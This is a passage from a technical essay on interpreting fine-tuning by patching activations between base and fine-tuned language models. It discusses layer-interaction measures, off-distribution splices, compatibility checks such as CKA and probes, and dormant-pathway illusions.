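In the familiar version, Zhou requested the format with an ordinary instruction. In the novel version, an invented code such as "::DAX::" replaced the instruction, with one fixed code for each format. The problems, required answers, number of updates and LoRA settings were the same in both. Zhou trained each version three times on each base model, with 1,928 examples per run, and tested it on 117 new problems in all four formats. All the trained models used the requested format at least 99.8 percent of the time.

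This test scores the first token of the answer, with the correct token as t⁺. The comparison token t⁻ is the base model's most probable wrong token when the prompt contains neither an instruction nor a code. The values of C were as follows:

| Base model | Run | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
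| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The invented codes raised C in all six runs, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. The required answers were identical, so the difference must come from how the models learned to recognise the request.

Zhou suggests that the base model's earlier layers already represent the right format when the instruction is familiar, so new late layers can build on that state. Those earlier layers cannot interpret an invented code until the LoRA changes them. This is plausible, but training could instead have taught the late layers to read the code directly, since it is part of the prompt in every run.

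The negative values for Llama need a different explanation, because they mean that the new late layers helped more on the base model's state than on the fine-tuned one. Perhaps the fine-tuned early layers had already made the right format so likely that even the base model's late layers produced it, which left the new late layers little to add. If so, part of the difference between the versions reflects how much the familiar LoRAs taught the early and late layers to do the same job. C stayed negative in two of the three Llama runs even with invented codes, so the experiment supports a shift towards dependence but not a rule that new codes always make late layers dependent.

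The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Zhou first took the comparison token t⁻ from each version's own prompt, found that the two versions shared it in only 2 of 468 cases, and switched to the common t⁻ before combining the results. Measured by the correct token's logit alone, the shift was 4.13 on Llama but only 2.15 on Qwen, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 5.05. Each model had only three runs, so the Qwen estimate in particular could change considerably if someone repeated the experiment.

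### What a late localization can establish

These results matter most for studies that trace a fine-tuned behaviour to a model's late layers. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), one such study, measures how far the prediction decoded from each layer is from the model's final prediction. Instruct models settle on their final prediction later than base models do. Putting the instruct model's late MLPs into the base model increased this delay by 0.34 nats, and the reverse swap reduced it by 0.51 nats. Swapping early or middle MLPs had much smaller effects in both directions, which suggests that the delay comes mainly from the late MLPs.

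The paper explicitly rejects the idea that the late MLPs are a self-contained module for instruction following, and the four-combination experiments support that caution. Inside the instruct models, Zhou found that the MLPs' support for the instruct token was concentrated in the late layers, at 0.99, compared with 0.14 in the middle layers and −0.09 in the early ones. Yet adding only the late MLPs' updates to the base model raised the margin by 0.004 logits. The preference becomes visible in the late MLPs, but they need the instruct model's earlier computation to produce it.

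Some of that computation takes place in the middle layers. In three model families, Zhou ran the instruct model's last two or three layers on the base model's state. Replacing the base model's middle MLPs with the instruct model's then raised the margin by 1.71 logits. Supplying the complete instruct state just below those last layers raised it by 5.15, so the middle MLPs accounted for about a third of that increase.

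Zhou recommends that any study that locates a change in late layers report Δ_B and C as well as the effect inside the fine-tuned model. Once both models are loaded, this adds only one forward pass per prompt, for the extra hybrid. A large Δ_B with a C near zero, as in OpenMath2, is good evidence that the late layers contain a change that works without the earlier ones. If Δ_B is small and C is large, the experimenter has found only the last stage of a change that begins in earlier layers.

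Even a large Δ_B describes only single tokens, because Zhou did not let the hybrids generate text freely. In the closest test, the four combinations scored fixed eight-token continuations written by the unpatched models. C was 2.71 for the full continuations and 1.17 for their first token alone, so the interaction does not vanish after one token. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, Zhou forced the first meaningful token on which the models disagreed and let the unpatched fine-tuned model finish the answer. Forcing the fine-tuned model's token instead of the base model's raised accuracy from 71.7 to 74.9 percent for Meta's Instruct model and from 78.4 to 80.9 percent for the final Tulu model. The choice of token evidently affects accuracy, but this test does not show how well OpenMath2's late layers would solve a whole problem on top of the base model.

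The same test would be useful for Goat and Llama-7B, because a cut just above layer 19 would separate Goat's Position Transmitters from most of the later look-up. This test would be a coarser but simpler version of swapping the Value Fetchers' inputs and weights.

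## When the recipient would never produce the spliced activations

A hybrid run gives the recipient an activation that it did not compute itself. This is not a problem if the recipient would produce a similar activation on some ordinary input, because its later layers learned to process activations of that kind. But a patch can also insert an off-distribution activation, meaning an activation or combination of activations that the recipient would not produce on any ordinary input. The later layers were not trained to process such activations, so the output may be poor evidence of what fine-tuning changed.

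### How a splice goes off-distribution

The two models may encode the same content differently. Suppose the base model marks the relevant box with the vector (1, 0), and a later head detects the mark by taking the dot product with (1, 0). If fine-tuning has moved the mark to (0, 1), the dot product is 0, so the base model's head does not detect the mark even though the patched activations contain it. If fine-tuning has instead scaled the mark to (3, 0), the dot product is 3 rather than 1. In a softmax over two options, a lead of 1 gives the right option 73 percent of the weight, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. The patch could therefore raise the base model's score without supplying better information about which box is relevant.

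Activations can also be normal individually but not together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying single coordinates from one state into another eventually produces such combinations for almost any shape that the natural states form. In the paper's simplest case, the states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. Patching between checkpoints can cause the same problem. If fine-tuning strengthened one head and weakened another to compensate, copying only the stronger head into the base model gives it more of the signal than either model normally has.

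Finally, errors can build up as the hybrid generates text, because each new token becomes input for the next step. If every token had an independent 1 percent chance of derailing the answer, only about 37 percent of 100-token answers would stay on track. Scores on a fixed text don't measure this buildup, since the experimenter supplies all the earlier tokens.

Dalton offers such a build-up as one possible explanation for a puzzling result in Olmo-3. Blocking attention to parts of a written solution changed predictions on a fixed text less in the supervised checkpoint than in the final one, but it disrupted newly generated text about equally in both. The repetition loops that followed some key-value cache patches may have developed in the same way.

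### Why shared pretrained weights help

The coordinates inside a network are partly arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons of an MLP, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Two models trained from different random starting weights are therefore likely to encode the same content in different directions. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with its base model's coordinates, and its later layers already read the directions its earlier layers write to. An update that moved a signal to a new direction without changing the layers that read it would usually make the predictions worse, so training tends to keep the existing directions.

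Longer training weakens this assurance. Over many updates, the layers that write a signal and the layers that read it can shift together, which preserves the fine-tuned model's output but makes its activations harder for the base model to use. LoRA restricts these shifts because a rank-32 correction can change a matrix's output in at most 32 directions, while full fine-tuning can change it in all of them. Small corrections in many layers may still add up.

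In the German-language experiments by Loos and Eberle, the fine-tuned cache worked much worse in the base model after the heaviest training. That is consistent with a loss of compatibility, although the fine-tuned model may have come to rely less on its cache. Full fine-tuning doesn't always cause a problem, since Llama-7B could use the head outputs of FLoat-7B.

### Checks for compatibility

The simplest check copies a model's activations back into the same model. Zhou did this for both checkpoints and reproduced the unpatched logits exactly. This check would catch an error that alters the activations between saving and inserting them, but it would miss code that consistently saves and inserts them at the wrong layer. It also involves only one model at a time, so it cannot detect a mismatch between two models.

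Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. Laubrock calculated it for prompts about the authorship of texts. In OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3, the base and post-trained checkpoints had CKA values of 0.97 to 0.999 at the text's tokens, but the medians were 0.65 to 0.85 at the position where the answer forms. In Gemma 3, the medians were 0.80 to 0.83 for the text and 0.20 to 0.31 for the answer position. Shared pretraining evidently leaves the two checkpoints much more alike at some positions than at others.

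High CKA values are weaker evidence than they look, because rotating all the activations leaves CKA unchanged. If one model represented every (1, 0) as (0, 1), and rotated everything else to match, CKA would be 1 even though the other model's heads could no longer use the signal. Laubrock also points out that CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs and many dimensions, and here there are 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions.

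A linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations, does respond to direction. Laubrock trained probes for authorship on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. The average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at the tokens of the text, but at the last position it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. However, Laubrock standardised each checkpoint's activations separately, which removes differences in scale, and a probe tests only the property it was trained on. Many of the probes on text tokens also reached the maximum score, which may hide a small mismatch.

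To test for a rotation directly, Zhou used half of each model pair's prompts to find the rotation that brought the two models' states closest together, then measured the upstream-dependence interaction on the other half. The interaction was 1.609 logits before correcting for the rotation and 1.615 after, so a single rotation of the whole space cannot explain it. The test could still miss a change of scale or a rotation that differs between kinds of prompt. It could also miss a shift in a few low-variance directions, because these hardly affect the overall fit.

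Another way to find serious damage is to measure the hybrid's perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Laubrock measured perplexity on 40 texts for models stitched together from two checkpoints, and found 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. These hybrids were still competent language models. But most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on the skill under study, so a hybrid can have low perplexity and still fail at that skill.

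An experimenter can also move gradually from the recipient's activation to the donor's:

z(α) = (1 − α) z_B + α z_F

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If the score collapses at intermediate values or jumps suddenly, the recipient may be unable to process part of the path. A smooth rise is reassuring but not conclusive, because a route the recipient never normally uses can also respond smoothly. A collapse is ambiguous too, because an average of two usable states may not be usable.

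Zhou tested whether the size of a change alone matters by scrambling it with signed permutations, which shuffle a vector's entries and flip some of their signs without altering its length. The scrambled change produced an effect 0.31 times the magnitude of the original effect. The direction of the change therefore matters, but a change of the same size in another direction still has some effect.

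Dalton's study of carries in addition includes a control for the disruption that comes from crossing checkpoints. Let m(h) be the log-probability margin in favour of the digit that would be right if the carry were different, after the recipient has received the donor's states h. The carry effect is

effect = m(h from the problem with the opposite carry) − m(h from the same problem)

Both terms involve the same two checkpoints, so subtracting one from the other cancels any disruption they share. The subtraction fails if the two donor problems cause different amounts of disruption. It also removes anything that fine-tuning changed equally on both problems. In a standard cross-model patch, the donor processes the same input as the recipient, so the second term is the experiment itself and cannot serve as its control.

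In Dalton's natural examples, patches between the checkpoints at layer 27 moved the margin for the target digit about as much on average as patches within a checkpoint, although the confidence intervals are wide. Patches within a checkpoint moved it by 0.29 and 0.27 nats, and patches between the checkpoints moved it by 0.38 and 0.21.

### Authorship and negated statements

Laubrock's experiments help us judge these checks because they include both clear successes and hybrids that behave like neither parent model. The models had to judge who wrote the textbook summaries and whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

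Laubrock scored each authorship answer by how much more probable the model found "KI" (AI) than "Mensch" (human), and averaged over both orders of the two options. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. It converts to d′ as follows:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion of the area lies. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1. The same formula measures how reliably the true statements score higher than the false ones.

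Supervised fine-tuning made both Apertus and OLMo 2 worse at judging the summaries, but it repaired their poor judgments of the negated statements. The table gives the results of exchanging the residual stream after layer 16 of 32, only at the positions that follow the text or statement:

| Judgment | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base with fine-tuned states | Fine-tuned with base states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
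| Authorship | Apertus | +0.43 | −0.04 | −0.42 | +0.41 |
| Authorship | OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.61 | +0.04 |
| Negation | Apertus | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 | −1.09 |
| Negation | OLMo 2 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 3.26 | 1.07 |

The value of 4.15 is the maximum for this number of statements. The Apertus base model ranked a true statement above a false one in only about 27 percent of pairs. With the fine-tuned states patched in, it ranked nearly all pairs correctly, so its upper layers must have been able to use those states.

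From about the middle of the network, the states after the text or statement carried most or all of the difference between the checkpoints. In OLMo 2, exchanging the states of the summaries had no effect at any layer tested.

The lower layers differed more between models, especially for negation. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's fine-tuned states into the base model produced 82 percent of the repair at layer 12, 33 percent at layer 16, and none from layer 20 onward. The share from the positions after the statement rose from 37 percent at layer 12 to 97 percent at layer 16. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. In Apertus, the statement's states never accounted for more than 23 percent of the repair, while the states after it already accounted for 96 percent at layer 10.

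Laubrock also patched two Gemma 3 models, whose answer positions had the lowest CKA values on the authorship prompts. Copying the post-trained states after the statement produced the whole repair from layer 20 in the 12B model, and 97 percent of it at layer 20 in the 4B model. These results are less certain because the Gemma base models put at most about a quarter of their probability on the two answer words, but they suggest that a patch can work despite low similarity.

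### Hybrids outside the range of both parents

The authorship results are harder to interpret. When the Apertus base model received the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states from after the text, its d′ fell to −0.48, below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. The base model ranked the AI text in a pair as more AI-like 62 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model 49 percent and the patched model 37 percent. The recovery score is 1.94, meaning the patch shifted the base model's d′ almost twice as far as fine-tuning did.

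The hybrid systematically ranked the texts in the wrong order. A simple loss of information cannot explain this, because it would bring d′ towards 0, not below it. The fine-tuned upper layers may partly correct for the changes below them, and the base model's upper layers lack that correction. The four-combination test gave similar evidence for the first 8 layers of Apertus. Alternatively, the base model's upper layers may process the fine-tuned states incorrectly in a way that happens to depend on the text's style.

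Some of the stitched models show signs that their later layers mishandle the spliced activations. The Apertus base model with the fine-tuned model's first 8 layers put only 39 percent of its probability on the two answer words, compared with 68 percent for the original base model and 83 percent for the fine-tuned model. Taking only the first layer from the fine-tuned model raised d′ to +0.73, well above the value for either parent. Six of the 18 stitched models for Apertus and 4 of the 18 for OLMo 2 were reliably outside their parents' range, even though their perplexity was normal.

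Patching only some token positions also produced odd combinations of activations. When Laubrock placed the question before the summary, patching in the fine-tuned states at the question moved the Apertus base model from +0.36 to +0.55, away from the fine-tuned model's −0.19. The states before, within and after the text evidently interacted, and the effects of patching them separately did not add up to the effect of patching them all.

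As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints on simple factual statements, which the checkpoints judged about equally well. The stitched models deviated from their parents by at most 0.02 for Apertus and 0.08 for OLMo 2, so stitching does not damage every judgment. But these judgments were well above chance, where small disturbances matter less. Laubrock did not test a judgment that is close to chance in both checkpoints, which would be a fairer control.

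### Dormant pathways

A patch can also produce exactly the expected answer through a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this a dormant pathway, and illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output y. The network first computes three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then combines them:

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

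The information travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. The two states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Copying only h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. If the experimenter instead copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, where the two states differ by 4/√2, the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5 again, although h₃ still contains the old value. The difference in h₁ between the two runs has activated h₂, which is never active on ordinary inputs.

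Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". The researchers trained a single direction in one MLP so that patching it would favour the wrong name. Patching it reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7 percent. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which the MLP's output matrix ignores, cut the reduction to 13.5 percent, and patching the whole MLP did not reduce the logit difference. By contrast, a direction they trained in the residual stream still had a strong effect without its disconnected part, and they consider it a faithful account of what the model does.

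Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small example partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its three coordinates can turn the supposedly illusory direction into the faithful one, so the distinction there depends on how one describes the network. They had already argued that a real transformer offers less freedom, because a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Although the definition remains disputed, a direction that has far more effect than the component containing it still needs an explanation.

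Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide a general one. They prove that when an experimenter splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the three-number network, which is linear, the sum is exact:

| Direction copied from the run with input 5 | Change in the output |
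|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| The whole state | +4 |

The first two directions normally cancel, and the illusion appears when a patch copies one without the other. Copying the whole state copies both. Comparing a part with the whole has a limit, though. In the table, the diagonal direction has exactly the same effect as the complete state, so it would not look suspicious.

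Training a direction to maximise its effect makes the problem more likely. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such a direction had three times the effect of replacing the whole final state. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead. The 16 directions in the months experiment by Todd and colleagues are less likely to have this problem, because they captured the largest differences between the two models and were not trained to raise accuracy. Their patches also never raised accuracy above the fine-tuned model's.

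Between two checkpoints, however, even a whole-state patch can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose fine-tuning changes the first step of the small network so that an input of 1 gives (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 0, 1). Copying this state into the base network raises the output from 1 to 3. The base network already had a weight of 2 on h₂, but its own first step always left h₂ at 0. The patch shows that the fine-tuned state is sufficient to raise the output. It would be wrong to infer that training had strengthened a route the base network was already using, which is the kind of conclusion Prakash and colleagues drew for entity tracking.

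Grant and colleagues likewise argue that the harm depends on the claim. If an unusual part of an activation lies in a direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, it cannot affect anything that receives the activation through that matrix, so it is harmless to most claims about the model's behaviour. But in one of their constructed examples, adding the average difference between two classes' activations flips the network's decision only by activating a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. Moving the patched activation back into the natural range deactivates the neuron and restores the original decision.

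They also show that such an effect can stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the patched network gives the expected answer as long as a separate context signal stays below 0.75. Above that, it switches to a third answer, which normally requires a signal of at least 1. Testing a patch on a single type of prompt could easily miss this.

Two of their suggested safeguards also apply to patches between checkpoints. An experimenter can record which neurons in layers after the patch become active in the hybrid run, and look for ones that stay inactive in the base model on ordinary text. The experimenter can also move the patched state back into the base model's natural range and check whether the gain survives. If it does, a dormant pathway is unlikely to be the cause. Losing the gain is weaker evidence, because the correction may have removed the improvement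 that fine-tuning introduced.

### Why gains and nulls deserve different weight

Damage rarely raises accuracy when there are many wrong answers. Suppose a patch does nothing except replace Llama-7B's answer with a random one of the seven objects on a share q of the prompts. Its accuracy then becomes

0.66 (1 − q) + q/7

This falls as q rises and reaches 0.40 when q is one half. The increase from 0.66 to about 0.82 after copying Goat's Value Fetchers is therefore good evidence that Llama could use their outputs. It doesn't rule out a dormant pathway or the removal of interference, but it makes a simple breakdown very unlikely.

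The argument is weaker when the recipient starts below chance, because a loss of information would move d′ towards 0 and so improve the score. On short chat messages, copying the base model's states after the text into the fine-tuned Apertus model raised its d′ from −0.73 to −0.27, which a loss of information could also have done. The patch in the other direction lowered the base model's d′ from −0.23 to −0.75. A loss of information cannot explain that drop, so it is better evidence that the states carry the difference. The repair of the negated statements is stronger evidence still, because a loss of information could have raised Apertus from −0.87 to about 0 but not to 4.15.

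Base-to-fine-tuned patches need particular care for this reason. A patch that removes a gain may have removed the improved information, or it may have broken the fine-tuned model. It helps to check whether the score stops near the base model's level or falls below it. A stronger check is whether the hybrid makes the same mistakes as the base model on the same prompts, since random damage would be unlikely to reproduce them.

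A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, because the copied activation may contain nothing that improves the answer or the recipient may be unable to use it. Patching within one model can help separate these explanations. In Dalton's controlled problems, the patches failed even when donor and recipient were the same checkpoint, with average effects of −0.006 and −0.016 nats. Incompatibility between checkpoints cannot explain those failures, so the more likely problem is the choice of layer and tokens, or the assumption that the carry is represented in one place.

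For the box task, a similar test could show why copying Goat's Position Detectors brought no comparable gain. The experimenter would run Goat on a prompt that asks about a different box and copy the Position Detectors' outputs into Llama. If Llama named the object in that box, it could evidently use these outputs, and the lack of an accuracy gain would be good evidence that arithmetic training had not improved them. If it did not, the missing gain would remain unexplained.
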